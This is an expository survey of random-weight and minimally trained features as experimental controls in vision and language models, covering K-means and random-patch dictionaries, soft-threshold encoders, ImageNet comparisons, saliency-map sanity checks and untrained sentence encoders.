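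Saxe and colleagues then trained the same 11 architectures, first learning the filters with an unsupervised algorithm called Topographic Independent Components Analysis (TICA). TICA adjusts the filters to make the outputs of the pooling units sparse, and keeps the filters at right angles to each other so that they stay different (Le, Ngiam and colleagues, *Tiled convolutional neural networks*, 2010). Saxe's group followed this with supervised training, which they stopped after 80 steps to save time.

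Training improved every architecture. On CIFAR-10-mono, the best trained network reached 59.5 per cent, 6.3 points above the best random one. Longer supervised training might have changed this gap.

But many trained networks scored lower than random networks with a different architecture. On NORB-mono, random 8-by-8 filters with stride 1 and 5-by-5 pooling got 89.6 per cent, while trained filters of the same size with stride 2 and 3-by-3 pooling got 86.5 per cent. On CIFAR-10-mono, random 4-by-4 filters got 53.2 per cent and trained 16-by-16 filters got 50.9 per cent, with the same stride and pooling.

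Learning still helped in these pairs, since each trained network beat its own random version. But a bad choice of filter size or stride can lower performance by more than training raises it. A new learning algorithm presented with a well-chosen architecture can therefore look better than an older one that has only been tried with a poor architecture, even if the new algorithm is no better.

### Searching for architectures without training

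Architectures that did well with random weights also tended to do well after training. Saxe and colleagues used this to search for architectures by scoring many candidates with random weights, then training only the best few. For one representative architecture on NORB-mono, learning the filters took 2.9 hours, supervised training 0.6 hours and fitting the classifier 0.1 hours. A random network needs only the last step, which makes it 36 times faster. On CIFAR-10-mono, the trained network took 28.1 hours and the random one took 1 hour, making it 28 times faster.

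The real saving is smaller, because accuracy varied a good deal between random draws and the group advised averaging over several. A lucky draw generally did not stay ahead after training, which suggests that the average reflects the architecture and the variation around it is due to chance. With ten draws per candidate, the saving drops from a factor of 36 to about 4 compared with training each candidate once.

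On both datasets, the best architecture after training was among the three that scored highest with random weights. Picking three of the 11 candidates at random for each dataset would include the best one both times with a probability of about 7 per cent, so the result is encouraging but not overwhelming. A harder test used two stacked square-pooling networks on full-colour CIFAR-10. The group searched over the first layer's settings with random weights, trained the most promising designs and compared them on held-out images. This search raised accuracy to 73.1 per cent, from 70.6 per cent with settings the group had chosen by experience. The random networks scored far lower, but their ranking was still informative enough to guide the search.

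Saxe and colleagues left open whether the correlation would hold in deeper and more varied networks. *Accelerating Multi-Objective Neural Architecture Search by Random-Weight Evaluation* (2021) applies nearly the same method to modern convolutional networks. It freezes a random network, trains a linear classifier on its output, and uses the error rate to judge the architecture. Later scores take even less computation, needing only a few passes through an untrained network. But Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRA-NAS*, conclude that no single score of this kind reliably beats counting the network's weights when the candidates vary in both size and structure. Saxe and colleagues did not compare their random-weight scores with a weight count. An architecture could do better both before and after training simply because it gives the classifier more features, as a smaller stride does.

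### Random weights on NORB, and a habit to adopt

In their last experiment, Saxe and colleagues tested random weights in an architecture that had produced one of the best published results on NORB. Le and colleagues had reached 96.1 per cent accuracy with it, using TICA and supervised training. A convolutional version with random weights and 48 feature maps instead of 16 reached 95.2 per cent. The fully trained network of Jarrett and colleagues had scored 94.4 per cent, and several deep models with learned features had scored between 92.8 and 93.5 per cent. K-means, a simple clustering method, scored higher than all of these models.

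Unlike the 96.1 per cent network, the random network uses the same filter at every position, and it is wider. Le and colleagues also reported a network that seems to match the random one more closely, with 48 maps, full convolution and filters that TICA had learned without labels. That network scored 94.5 per cent, slightly below the random one. The two scores come from different papers, so small differences in setup could explain the gap, but there is no sign here that sparse feature learning alone improved on random filters.

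In the NORB experiment of Jarrett and colleagues, by contrast, random filters did badly when there were many labels, and the small size of that network is a likely reason. With the dimensions that Le and colleagues report, 48 maps of 625 units each would give the classifier 30,000 features, so a useless filter would matter much less.

Saxe and colleagues concluded that researchers should report how their architecture performs with random weights as well as after training. The difference is what learning contributed. Reporting both would help identify good learning algorithms paired with bad architectures, and good architectures whose success people credit to the algorithm.

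*Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models* (Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim, 2026) gives the same advice for networks that learn from large collections of time series and then serve as general feature extractors. It compared seven such models with copies that had random weights. Over 183 comparisons, pretraining added 2.58 points of accuracy on average, but the random copy was more accurate in 53. On the 24 datasets where every method had a result, ROCKET, a method built on random convolutional filters, had the highest average accuracy, at 75.4 per cent, compared with 73.1 per cent for the best pretrained model.

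*Big Models, Small Gains* (Jain, Kar and colleagues, 2026), which cites the 2011 paper, found larger benefits from pretraining, up to 23 points over a random copy. Yet none of the pretrained features reliably beat the best method that needs no pretraining. Adding features from a pretrained network called Reverso to a ROCKET-style classifier improved its accuracy on recordings of insect wingbeats. But with 1 per cent of the labels, the pretrained network and its random copy improved accuracy by practically the same amount, 2.6 and 2.7 points. Without the random-weight control, the researchers could have wrongly credited this gain to pretraining.

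## K-means and random patches against learned sparse dictionaries

Two Stanford papers from 2011 tested simple methods that, unlike random filters, use information from images, but learn much less from them than sparse coding or a sparse autoencoder does. Coates and colleagues clustered image patches with K-means. Coates and Ng used an even simpler method, filling a dictionary with randomly chosen patches. On CIFAR-10, each method scored at least as well as the standard sparse method in the same paper.

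### K-means in the standard pipeline

Both papers follow the usual patch-based procedure, pooling the features within each quadrant of the image before training a linear classifier. On CIFAR-10, each patch is 6 by 6 pixels with three colour channels, or 108 numbers, and fits into a 32-by-32 image at 729 positions.

After evening out brightness and contrast, the researchers whiten the patches. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so most of the variation among patches lies along a few smooth patterns. Whitening removes these correlations. In the version that Coates describes, one computes the mean μ of the patches and their covariance matrix, factors this matrix as VΛVᵀ, and replaces each patch x with

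VΛ^(−1/2)Vᵀ(x − μ).

Whitening divides the variation along each independent direction by its standard deviation. For example, two neighbouring pixels might have a variance of 9 in the direction where both get brighter together, and 1 in the direction where one gets brighter and the other darker. Whitening divides values along the first direction by 3 and leaves those along the second unchanged, so an edge between the two pixels counts as much as a change in their shared brightness.

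K-means places K points, called centroids, close to the data. It assigns every patch to its nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the average of its patches, and repeats. The centroids serve as the dictionary. The method has no sparsity penalty, and K is the only parameter to tune.

Coates and colleagues used two encoders with them. The hard encoder outputs 1 for the nearest centroid and 0 for all others. The "triangle" encoder is softer. If zₖ is the distance from the patch to centroid k, and μ(z) is the average of these distances, feature k is

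fₖ(x) = max(0, μ(z) − zₖ).

If a patch is at distances 2, 3 and 7 from three centroids, the average distance is 4, so the triangle encoder gives features of 2, 1 and 0. The hard encoder would give 1, 0 and 0, which doesn't show that the second centroid was nearly as close as the first. The triangle encoder sets roughly half the features to zero.

The main competitors were a sparse autoencoder and a sparse restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM), a probabilistic model with hidden units that are either on or off. Both learn weights W and offsets b under a penalty that keeps the hidden units' average activity low, and encode a patch x as g(Wx + b), where the sigmoid function g maps any number to between 0 and 1. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with 1,600 features unless noted. The NORB column uses the version of the toy photographs that Jarrett and colleagues had used.

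| Method | CIFAR-10 | NORB |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 73.4 | 96.9 |
| Sparse RBM | 72.4 | 96.2 |
| K-means, hard | 68.6 | 96.9 |
| K-means, triangle | 77.9 | 97.0 |
| K-means, triangle, 4,000 features | 79.6 | 97.2 |

The 79.6 per cent was higher than every previously published result on CIFAR-10, including 78.9 per cent for a two-layer convolutional deep belief network. A linear classifier on raw pixels had scored 37.3 per cent.

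The two K-means rows for 1,600 features use the same learning algorithm and differ only in the encoder. K-means accuracy was 4.8 points below the sparse autoencoder's with one encoder and 4.5 points above it with the other, a difference of 9.3 points. The higher score therefore isn't quite enough to conclude that K-means learns better features. Tuning may also have affected the comparison. The autoencoder and the RBM have several settings, which the group tuned for each patch size but not for every experiment, because that would have taken too long.

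On NORB, all four methods scored within 0.8 points of each other with 1,600 features, and all did better than the 94.4 per cent of Jarrett and colleagues' fully trained two-stage network. Coates and colleagues took this as a sign that the high scores were due more to the structure of the network than to the learning algorithm.

### Stride, feature count and whitening

The group varied one setting at a time to find out which parts of the structure mattered, measuring accuracy on held-out CIFAR-10 training images. The stride had a large effect. Increasing it from 1 to 2 lowered accuracy by at least 3 points, and increasing it to 4 lowered accuracy by at least 5. A sparse RBM with a stride of 2 did only about as well as hard K-means with a stride of 1, so doubling the stride cancelled the advantage of the more sophisticated method.

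Nearly every algorithm also improved as the number of features rose from 100 to 1,600. Patches of 6 pixels worked best overall, and patches of 12 pixels were no better than smaller ones and sometimes worse.

These settings can easily distort a comparison between algorithms, because slow algorithms force researchers to choose less demanding settings. True sparse coding has to solve an optimization problem at every patch position, which at a stride of 1 means more than 40 million problems for the 60,000 images of CIFAR-10. A researcher with limited computing power might choose a stride of 4, which leaves only 49 positions per image, or learn fewer features. K-means with the triangle encoder is fast enough to run with the best settings. This speed is a practical advantage, but it is weak evidence of which algorithm learns the better dictionary.

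Whitening was crucial for K-means, but its effect on the sparse autoencoder and the RBM was ambiguous. K-means uses Euclidean distance, so without whitening the smooth, high-variance patterns dominate the clustering. Whitening also improved random-patch dictionaries considerably in *Compute Less to Get More* (2014).

Whitening also changed the K-means centroids, which became small, sharply localized edges very similar to those that the autoencoder and the RBM learned. Researchers had often displayed such edge detectors as a sign that a feature-learning algorithm was working. Because K-means also finds them, their presence is not evidence that a sparsity penalty or a sophisticated model was needed.

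Coates and colleagues suggested that a large number of nonlinear features makes the classes easier to separate with a linear classifier, regardless of how the features were trained. If that is true, even an untrained dictionary should do well. They did not test one in this paper. They also paired each learning algorithm with its own encoder, so their experiments could not separate the dictionary's contribution from the encoder's.

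### Every dictionary with every encoder

Sparse coding had repeatedly beaten clustering on recognition benchmarks. Coates and Ng wanted to know whether it learned a better dictionary or just encoded images better, so they built dictionaries of 1,600 vectors in several ways and combined each with several encoders.

Some of the dictionaries came from sparse coding, a sparse RBM and a sparse autoencoder. For the last two, the researchers kept the weights and discarded the offsets. Others came from orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP), which resembles sparse coding but allows at most k nonzero coefficients, chosen greedily one at a time, instead of penalizing the coefficients. OMP-1, which uses a single vector per patch, is closely related to K-means. Two dictionaries involved no learning, one made of whitened patches sampled at random from the data and the other of Gaussian noise. The researchers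 scaled every dictionary vector to length 1.

The encoders included sparse coding, OMP and the soft threshold max(0, dⱼ·x − α), with the same α for every dictionary vector. With each encoder, the researchers recorded positive and negative matches as separate features, so 1,600 vectors gave 3,200 features in each of four quadrants, or 12,800 per image. They also tried each dictionary with its "natural" encoder, the one that normally goes with its training algorithm. For the two untrained dictionaries, this was a soft threshold with α = 0.

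The next table shows the most informative CIFAR-10 results, in per cent. The researchers obtained them by cross-validation, repeatedly training on four fifths of the training images and testing on the rest. Each number is for the best settings they found for that combination.

| Dictionary | Natural encoder | Sparse coding | OMP-1 | Soft threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 70.5 | 74.0 | 65.8 | 73.2 |
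| Random patches | 76.0 | 76.6 | 70.1 | 78.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.8 | 76.5 | 68.8 | 76.7 |
| Sparse coding | 77.9 | 78.5 | 70.8 | 78.5 |
| OMP-1 | 71.4 | 78.7 | 71.4 | 78.9 |
| OMP-10 | 75.3 | 79.0 | 70.7 | 79.4 |

Sparse coding's advantage over OMP-1 came entirely from its encoder. When each dictionary is used with its natural encoder, as in earlier studies, sparse coding beats OMP-1 by 6.5 points, 77.9 to 71.4. When both dictionaries use the sparse coding encoder, OMP-1 scores 78.7 and sparse coding 78.5.

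Random patches do nearly as well. With the soft threshold they reach 78.1 per cent, 1.3 points below the best learned dictionary and 1.4 points above the weights of the sparse autoencoder. Changing the encoder matters much more: for random patches, replacing OMP-1 with the soft threshold adds 8 points. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the autoencoder, because training had fitted its weights to a sigmoid and to the offsets that the researchers threw away. Still, with its natural encoder it does worse, at 74.8 per cent. (Coates gives 72.9 for this cell in the dissertation.)

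Random patches carry the data's statistics and random noise does not, so they are very different baselines. With the soft threshold, a dictionary of random noise scores 73.2 per cent, one of randomly sampled patches scores 78.1, and the best learned dictionary scores 79.4. Sampling patches therefore gains 4.9 of the 6.2 points between noise and the best learned dictionary. This suggests that the dictionary should resemble the data, but that on this task the resemblance takes almost no learning.

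Whitening removes the correlations between pixels, so whitened patches are like Gaussian noise in this respect. Their advantage over noise must therefore come from structure that correlations don't capture, such as sharp edges. The noise baseline also depends partly on the data, since its inputs have gone through the same whitening.

Coates and Ng then retrained several of the best systems on the full training set and measured their accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. Random patches with the soft threshold scored 79.1 per cent, against 78.8 for sparse coding used as both dictionary and encoder. This difference is within the sampling error, since the standard error of each score is about 0.4 points with 10,000 test images. Apart from the classifier and the whitening, the random-patch system had only one number to fit, the threshold α. OMP-10 with the soft threshold reached 80.1 per cent. A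 larger OMP-1 dictionary of 6,000 vectors reached 81.5 per cent, the best known result on CIFAR-10 at the time.

The researchers explained the results by saying that a dictionary only has to "roughly tile the space of the input data". If every common kind of patch has some dictionary vectors near it, a few vectors will match any new patch strongly, and the classifier can use those matches to identify the kind of patch. K-means places centroids where patches are dense, and random sampling does much the same because it picks more patches from those regions.

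This conclusion is about classification accuracy. The linear classifier combines 12,800 features, so it can make up for a lot of redundancy and imprecision in individual features. Two dictionaries can therefore tie on accuracy even if one's individual vectors correspond much better to meaningful parts of images.

### One step of sparse coding

Surprisingly, the soft threshold is competitive with sparse coding, which solves an optimization problem for every patch. Denil (2012), in *Recklessly Approximate Sparse Coding*, showed that the soft threshold is the result of stopping sparse coding after its first step.

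The relevant problem is sparse coding with coefficients that cannot be negative. For a fixed dictionary D, it asks for the s ≥ 0 that minimizes

½‖Ds − x‖² + λ Σⱼ sⱼ.

The factor ½ simplifies the algebra and only changes the scale of λ. A standard way to solve this is proximal gradient descent, which repeats two operations. The first moves s in the direction that most quickly reduces the squared error:

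v = s − a Dᵀ(Ds − x),

where a is the step size. The second takes the penalty into account by replacing v with the u ≥ 0 that minimizes

aλ Σⱼ uⱼ + ½‖u − v‖².

Each coefficient can be solved separately here. Setting the derivative aλ + uⱼ − vⱼ to zero gives uⱼ = vⱼ − aλ. If that is negative, the best allowed value is 0, so

uⱼ = max(0, vⱼ − aλ).

Now start from s = 0, the sparsest possible code, with a step size of 1. Since Ds is zero, the first operation gives v = Dᵀx, a list of how well each dictionary vector matches the input. The second operation then gives

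uⱼ = max(0, dⱼ·x − λ),

which is the soft threshold with α = λ. To get separate features for positive and negative matches, as Coates and Ng did, one adds the negative of every vector to the dictionary.

A step size of 1 is too large for running the full algorithm. Convergence is guaranteed for steps smaller than 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD, and that eigenvalue is at least 14.8 for 1,600 unit-length vectors in 108 dimensions. But the size of the first step doesn't affect the classifier, because it multiplies every feature by the same constant and the pipeline rescales the features before training the classifier.

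The small example from the first section shows what a single step misses. The input is (1, 1) and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The matches are 1, 1 and 1.41, so with λ = 0.5 the soft threshold gives the code (0.5, 0.5, 0.91). The full solution is (0, 0, 0.91), because once the diagonal vector accounts for most of the input, using either of the other two would add more penalty than it removes error. The first step misses this because it computes each coefficient independently. The soft threshold therefore activates the right vector but also others that resemble it.

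The triangle encoder turns out to be nearly the same thing. If one uses squared distances, and every centroid has length 1, the formula simplifies to

fₖ(x) = 2 max(0, dₖ·x − m(x)),

where m(x) is the average match over all centroids. This is a soft threshold whose level adapts to each patch.

The encoder of a modern sparse autoencoder also has this form when its activation function is ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Fawzi, Davies and Frossard (2014), in *Dictionary learning for fast classification based on soft-thresholding*, noted that the soft threshold is a layer of ReLU units that all have the offset −α. The SAE computes z = max(0, Wx + b) and reconstructs the input as Dz + c. If W equals Dᵀ and each offset bⱼ equals −λ − dⱼ·c, then z is exactly the first step of non-negative sparse coding on x − c. Training can set W and b to other values, which can compensate for some of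 the errors of a single step. The sparse autoencoder in the 2011 experiments used a sigmoid instead, so its score does not directly test the modern design.

Denil took the proof to explain why soft-threshold features work well, since sparse codes were already known to be good for classification, and to show that even a very poor solution to the sparse coding problem can support a good classifier.

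But these two lessons are hard to reconcile. If the soft threshold works because it approximates sparse coding, a better approximation should work better, and Denil's experiments do not clearly support this. The experiments used a K-means dictionary of 1,600 vectors and ran several sparse coding algorithms for different numbers of steps. Three of the algorithms reached a best accuracy between 77.3 and 77.5 per cent on CIFAR-10. For two of these three, accuracy was lower after many steps than after one. That was partly because Denil had tuned λ for a single step, so it doesn't show that full sparse coding is worse. However, how well a code reconstructed the input was also "surprisingly uncorrelated" with how well it supported classification. *Learning Simple Thresholded Features with Sparse Support Recovery* (2018) similarly objects that it was unclear how closely thresholded features approximate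 sparse codes, or in what sense they can replace them.

The derivation shows where the soft threshold comes from, but does not fully explain why it works well for classification. Coates and colleagues give a simpler explanation, that many nonlinear features make classes easier to separate. This explanation does not depend on how good the approximation is.

### When labels are few

Coates and Ng repeated their comparison on a harder version of NORB, in which the toys are off-centre and have cluttered backgrounds, and on Caltech-101 with 30 labelled images per category. For Caltech-101, they replaced raw patches with SIFT descriptors. Each descriptor is a list of 128 numbers that summarizes the edge directions around a point using a hand-designed rule. "Random patches" for this dataset means randomly sampled descriptors. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

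| Dictionary | NORB, sparse coding | NORB, soft threshold | Caltech-101, sparse coding | Caltech-101, soft threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 93.8 | 93.1 | 67.2 | 66.6 |
| Random patches | 95.0 | 93.6 | 72.6 | 64.3 |
| Sparse coding | 94.1 | 93.5 | 72.6 | 67.7 |
| OMP-1 | 94.2 | 92.6 | 71.9 | 63.2 |

On NORB, random patches with the sparse coding encoder scored 95.0 per cent, higher than any learned dictionary and the previous record of 94.4 per cent, set by a convolutional network. A dictionary of random noise scored within half a point of the sparse coding dictionary. The soft threshold encoder was slightly less accurate than sparse coding, but it took an hour, while sparse coding took more than seven hours on 40 processor cores.

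On Caltech-101, by contrast, accuracy with random patches drops from 72.6 per cent with the sparse coding encoder to 64.3 with the soft threshold. The researchers traced much of this drop to the small number of labels. To check, they trained the CIFAR-10 classifier on varying numbers of labelled images, using the same OMP-1 dictionary throughout. Sparse coding was much better with few labels, but the two encoders performed equally well with plenty. Sparse coding also did better on STL-10, which has only 100 labelled images per category and many unlabelled ones, reaching 59.0 per cent against 54.9 for the soft threshold.

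These results favour sparse coding as an encoder but do not show that it learns a useful dictionary. On Caltech-101, the learned sparse coding dictionary and the randomly sampled descriptors both reach 72.6 per cent when used with the sparse coding encoder. The STL-10 comparison does not vary the dictionary. Sparse coding is plausibly the better encoder because it removes redundant activations from the code, as the small example illustrates. With the soft threshold, the classifier has to learn from labels how to handle them.

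With the soft threshold, learning the dictionary did help on Caltech-101, by 3.4 points over sampled descriptors. Random noise also beat the sampled descriptors, by 2.3 points, the opposite of the result on CIFAR-10. The fixed threshold may explain this. SIFT descriptors contain no negative numbers, and the researchers did not whiten them, so any two descriptors match to some extent and a fixed threshold may let too many features through. When the researchers adjusted the threshold for each input so that exactly 20 features were active, the sparse coding dictionary improved from 67.7 to 70.1 per cent. They did not report this variant for the other dictionaries.

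### Small and very large dictionaries

All these dictionaries were large. Coates and Ng expected learning to matter more for small ones, because a few vectors can cover the input space only if they are well placed, but they did not test this.

Fawzi and colleagues compared K-means, a sparse coding dictionary and randomly chosen training examples with their own algorithm, LAST, which learns the dictionary and the classifier together from labels. They used the soft threshold as the encoder throughout. One task was to distinguish patches of two textures, bark and wood grain. With small dictionaries, LAST was clearly better than the methods that did not train the two jointly, but with about 400 vectors all methods were about equally accurate. On a harder pair of textures, LAST was the most accurate at every dictionary size from 10 to 400. In distinguishing deer from horses in CIFAR-10 images,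 LAST reached 77 per cent accuracy with two dictionary vectors, which K-means did not reach with 400.

This supports the expectation that learning matters for small dictionaries, but it is mainly evidence for learning from labels, because LAST learns vectors that separate deer from horses, while K-means and sparse coding learn vectors that resemble the data. Of the methods with less training, K-means did better than random examples, which fits the idea that placing the vectors carefully helps when there are few of them. The number of vectors needed also depends on the task, as the two texture pairs show.

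At the other extreme, Thiry, Belilovsky and colleagues (2021), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods*, used up to 60,000 random patches. Their main encoder is even cruder than the soft threshold. For each image patch, it outputs 1 for the nearest 40 per cent of dictionary patches and 0 for the rest. With a linear classifier, this reached 86.7 per cent on CIFAR-10, and a smoother version reached 86.9. The group also used a better classifier than the 2011 work and trained it on randomly flipped and shifted copies of the images, so the bigger dictionary explains only part of the increase.

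Replacing the patches with Gaussian noise lowered accuracy by 8.1 points to 78.6 per cent, a larger gap than Coates and Ng had found. In a smaller system with 2,048 patches, taking the patches from ImageNet instead of CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. The benefit of the patches therefore seems to come from properties of photographs in general, not of the ten CIFAR-10 categories. Training this smaller dictionary on the labels, together with the classifier, changed accuracy by only 0.1 point, so randomly sampled patches gave about the same accuracy as patches optimized for the task.

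Thiry and colleagues also tested the method on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. With 2,048 random patches and a linear classifier, its top prediction was correct for 36.0 per cent of the images, compared with 18.9 per cent for an earlier nine-layer convolutional network with random weights. With one trained hidden layer in the classifier, the correct category was among the top five predictions for 62.1 per cent. A fully trained 50-layer network limited to similarly small patches reached 70.0 per cent on the same measure, but it used sharper images, 224 pixels on a side instead of 64, so the gap of about eight points is not due to learning alone.

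## Untrained networks as controls between 2012 and 2022

After 2012, vision researchers had little reason to keep asking whether learned features beat random ones. They mostly trained whole networks on labels, and on large labelled datasets those networks did far better than random features. A few years later, researchers began using untrained networks again, this time as controls for methods that explain or measure what a trained network has learned.

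### The turn to supervised training

In their 2011 follow-up, Jarrett and colleagues asked whether pretraining the filters without labels still helped. On Caltech-101, a two-stage system with rectification and normalization scored 66.2 per cent with pretraining and 65.4 per cent when supervised training started from random filters, a difference within the error bars.

The group then moved the sparsity into supervised training by adding to the classification loss a penalty on the absolute size of the network's outputs. With random initial filters, the network reached 69.0 per cent. Their best system reached 70.6 per cent, but it needed a more complicated encoder and a form of pretraining that also used the labels. So sparsity helped on Caltech-101, but a separate phase of feature learning added little.

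They concluded that complex pretraining was unnecessary unless pretraining on larger image regions instead of isolated patches helped. It did help on CIFAR-10, where the best system pretrained this way scored 77.6 per cent, against 73.1 per cent for supervised training with the sparsity penalty. The conclusion therefore fits Caltech-101 better than CIFAR-10.

The 2012 ImageNet competition had far more influence. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained a network of five convolutional and three further layers, with 60 million weights, on ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled photographs. An average of seven such networks won the competition. Its top five guesses missed the correct category for 15.3 per cent of the test images, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. On the 2010 competition's data, a single network had an error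 of 17.0 per cent by the same measure, against 28.2 per cent for that year's best entry, an average of six sparse-coding models.

Krizhevsky and colleagues used no unsupervised pretraining, although they expected it to help. They thought the 2009 findings on Caltech-101 concerned a different problem, because the main difficulty with so few images is overfitting. Their form of normalization lowered top-1 error by only 1.4 percentage points, far less than the gain from normalization with random filters in 2009.

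Because ImageNet supplied so many labels, researchers had less reason to learn from unlabelled images. In an epilogue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton write that the vision community switched to deep networks within a year or two. They call the dataset "the essential missing ingredient".

### How far random filters fall behind on ImageNet

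Zhang, Isola and Efros (2016), in *Split-Brain Autoencoders*, measured the gap between trained and untrained networks layer by layer. They froze networks similar to AlexNet (2012), trained a linear classifier on the output of each convolutional layer, and measured its accuracy on ImageNet, where random guessing would score 0.1%.

| Weights | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
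| Random | 11.6 | 17.1 | 16.9 | 16.3 | 14.1 |
| Autoencoder | 12.9 | 20.1 | 18.5 | 15.1 | 11.5 |
| Split-brain autoencoder | 17.7 | 29.3 | 35.4 | 35.2 | 32.8 |
| Trained on labels | 19.3 | 36.3 | 44.2 | 48.3 | 50.5 |

Accuracy stops rising after the second layer with random weights but keeps rising with trained weights, so the gap grows from 7.7 points at the first layer to 36.4 at the fifth. The systems of 2009 to 2011 had one or two layers of filters, too few to show this pattern.

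The autoencoder row is more relevant to sparse feature learning. The autoencoder's features were never more than 3 points better than random ones, and in the last two layers they were worse. The split-brain network, in which one half predicts colour from lightness and the other half predicts lightness from colour, did much better. So training on labels or on a harder prediction task clearly beat random weights on ImageNet, but plain reconstruction did not. The autoencoder had no sparsity penalty, so this result does not directly apply to sparse autoencoders.

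In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues had tested the 2009 result on ImageNet in another way. They fixed the lowest layers at random values and trained all the layers above them on labels. Accuracy fell quickly when the first one or two layers were random, and was close to guessing with three or more. Two layers copied from a network trained on other categories worked almost perfectly. Yosinski and colleagues cautioned that their network differed from the 2009 recognizer in its size, nonlinearity, pooling and normalization. The near-chance scores also seem to understate how useful random layers are, since a linear classifier in the table still gets 16.9 per cent from a third random layer. The upper layers may have been hard to train on top of random ones.

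The difference between random and trained features remained hard to see on small datasets. On CIFAR-10, Thiry and colleagues reached 88.5 per cent accuracy with random patches and one trained hidden layer, against 89.1 for a fully trained network of the 2012 type. In *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) froze all the filters of very deep networks at random values and trained only a scale and an offset for each feature map. These networks reached 82 per cent on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet the correct category was among their top five guesses for only 32 per cent of the images.

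Random convolutional features performed poorly on ImageNet but still carried useful signal, which Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) used as a starting point for training in *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features*. They grouped the outputs of a random network with K-means, trained the network to predict each image's group, and repeated the two steps. They attributed the initial signal to the network's convolutional structure.

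### Saliency maps from randomized networks

A saliency map is meant to mark the pixels of an image that mattered most for a network's prediction. Researchers often judged these maps by eye, and a map that outlined the bird in a picture of a bird looked convincing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) asked whether the map would look different if the network had learned nothing.

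They tested several methods. The simplest computes the gradient, which is how much the score for a category changes when a pixel changes slightly. Guided Backpropagation works backwards through the network in the same way, but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU. GradCAM produces a coarser map by adding up the last convolutional layer's feature maps, with weights taken from the gradient. Guided GradCAM multiplies the GradCAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map.

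In the main test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of a trained ImageNet classifier with random ones in 17 steps, starting nearest the output and continuing until no learned weights were left. At each step they compared the saliency map with the original. In a second version, they randomized one layer at a time and kept the rest. A method that depends on what the network learned should give a very different map once the learned weights are gone.

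Gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed, however many layers were randomized. Results for other methods were mixed. Integrated Gradients maps still showed the outline of the bird after several steps of randomization, but their correlation with the original maps fell to about zero almost immediately when the calculation included the sign of each value. The outline came from the image itself, because Integrated Gradients multiplies pixel values by averaged gradients. Where a pixel is zero, as in the black background of a handwritten digit, the product is zero whatever the gradient.

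Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing methods to an edge detector, a classical tool that finds sharp transitions in an image without any training. They explained the resemblance with a one-layer network similar to the one Saxe and colleagues had analysed. Suppose a row of pixels has brightness 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, and the network slides the arbitrary filter (1, −0.5) along it, sets negative outputs to zero and adds up the rest. Away from the ends and the edge, each pixel affects the total through both filter weights, so its gradient is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. At the edge, the filter's output is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which the network sets to zero. The last dark pixel then has a gradient of −0.5 and the first bright one a gradient of 1, so the edge stands out even though the filter is untrained.

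This shows how an architecture alone can produce a plausible picture. Not every gradient map is an edge map, though, since the plain gradient passed the test in deeper networks.

In a companion test, the group trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorized more than 95 per cent of the training examples, though they did no better than chance on new images. For a handwritten zero, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant.

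*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a reply from 2021, disputes what a failure means, because the outcome depends on the images used. If a picture contains a single object on a plain background, the trained network may rely on the object's edges, and a random network may respond to the same edges. A correct explanation of the trained network would then resemble the map from the random one. The reply therefore uses images that combine several objects or parts of objects, so that the relevant region is separate from the rest. Guided Backpropagation passes this version of the test, according to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023).

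The objection weakens the verdict on particular methods, but not the reason for running the control. A map that is the same for a trained and a random network can't show what training changed. Passing the test is also weak evidence for a method, because one that turned the weights into meaningless noise would pass too. Later researchers kept the randomization test and extended it. The 2023 study applied it to networks that locate objects as well as name them. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) also stresses that some numerical measures distinguished the maps made before randomization from those made after it when people could not tell them apart by eye, so the result can depend on the choice of measure.

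### Sentence encoders without training

Wieting and Kiela (2019) used random networks in language research much as the vision researchers had, and their paper, *No Training Required*, cited both the 2009 Caltech-101 study and Saxe and colleagues. A sentence encoder turns a sentence into a single list of numbers for a classifier, usually starting from word embeddings that another algorithm has already learned. Wieting and Kiela wanted to know how much the encoder's own training added.

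They compared two well-known encoders with three random ones. InferSent had learned from labelled sentence pairs to predict whether one sentence implies the other. SkipThought had trained for about a month to predict the sentences before and after a given one. The simplest random encoder multiplies every word vector by one random matrix and pools the results, ignoring word order. The other two, a random LSTM and an echo state network, read the words in sequence. An echo state network limits its random weights so that the influence of earlier words fades. The researchers trained only a linear classifier on top of each encoder.

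The table gives percentage accuracy on five of the ten tasks. The method in the first row pools the word vectors directly, which produces 300 numbers per sentence. SkipThought produces 4,800, and all the other methods produce 4,096.

| Encoder | Film reviews | Product reviews | Subjectivity | Question type | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled word vectors | 77.3 | 78.6 | 91.3 | 81.5 | 78.7 |
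| Random projection | 77.4 | 79.5 | 91.9 | 88.8 | 82.7 |
| Random LSTM | 77.2 | 78.7 | 91.9 | 86.5 | 81.8 |
| Echo state network | 78.1 | 80.0 | 92.6 | 87.9 | 83.1 |
| InferSent | 79.7 | 83.4 | 92.6 | 90.8 | 84.1 |
| SkipThought | 79.4 | 83.1 | 93.7 | 88.4 | 79.5 |

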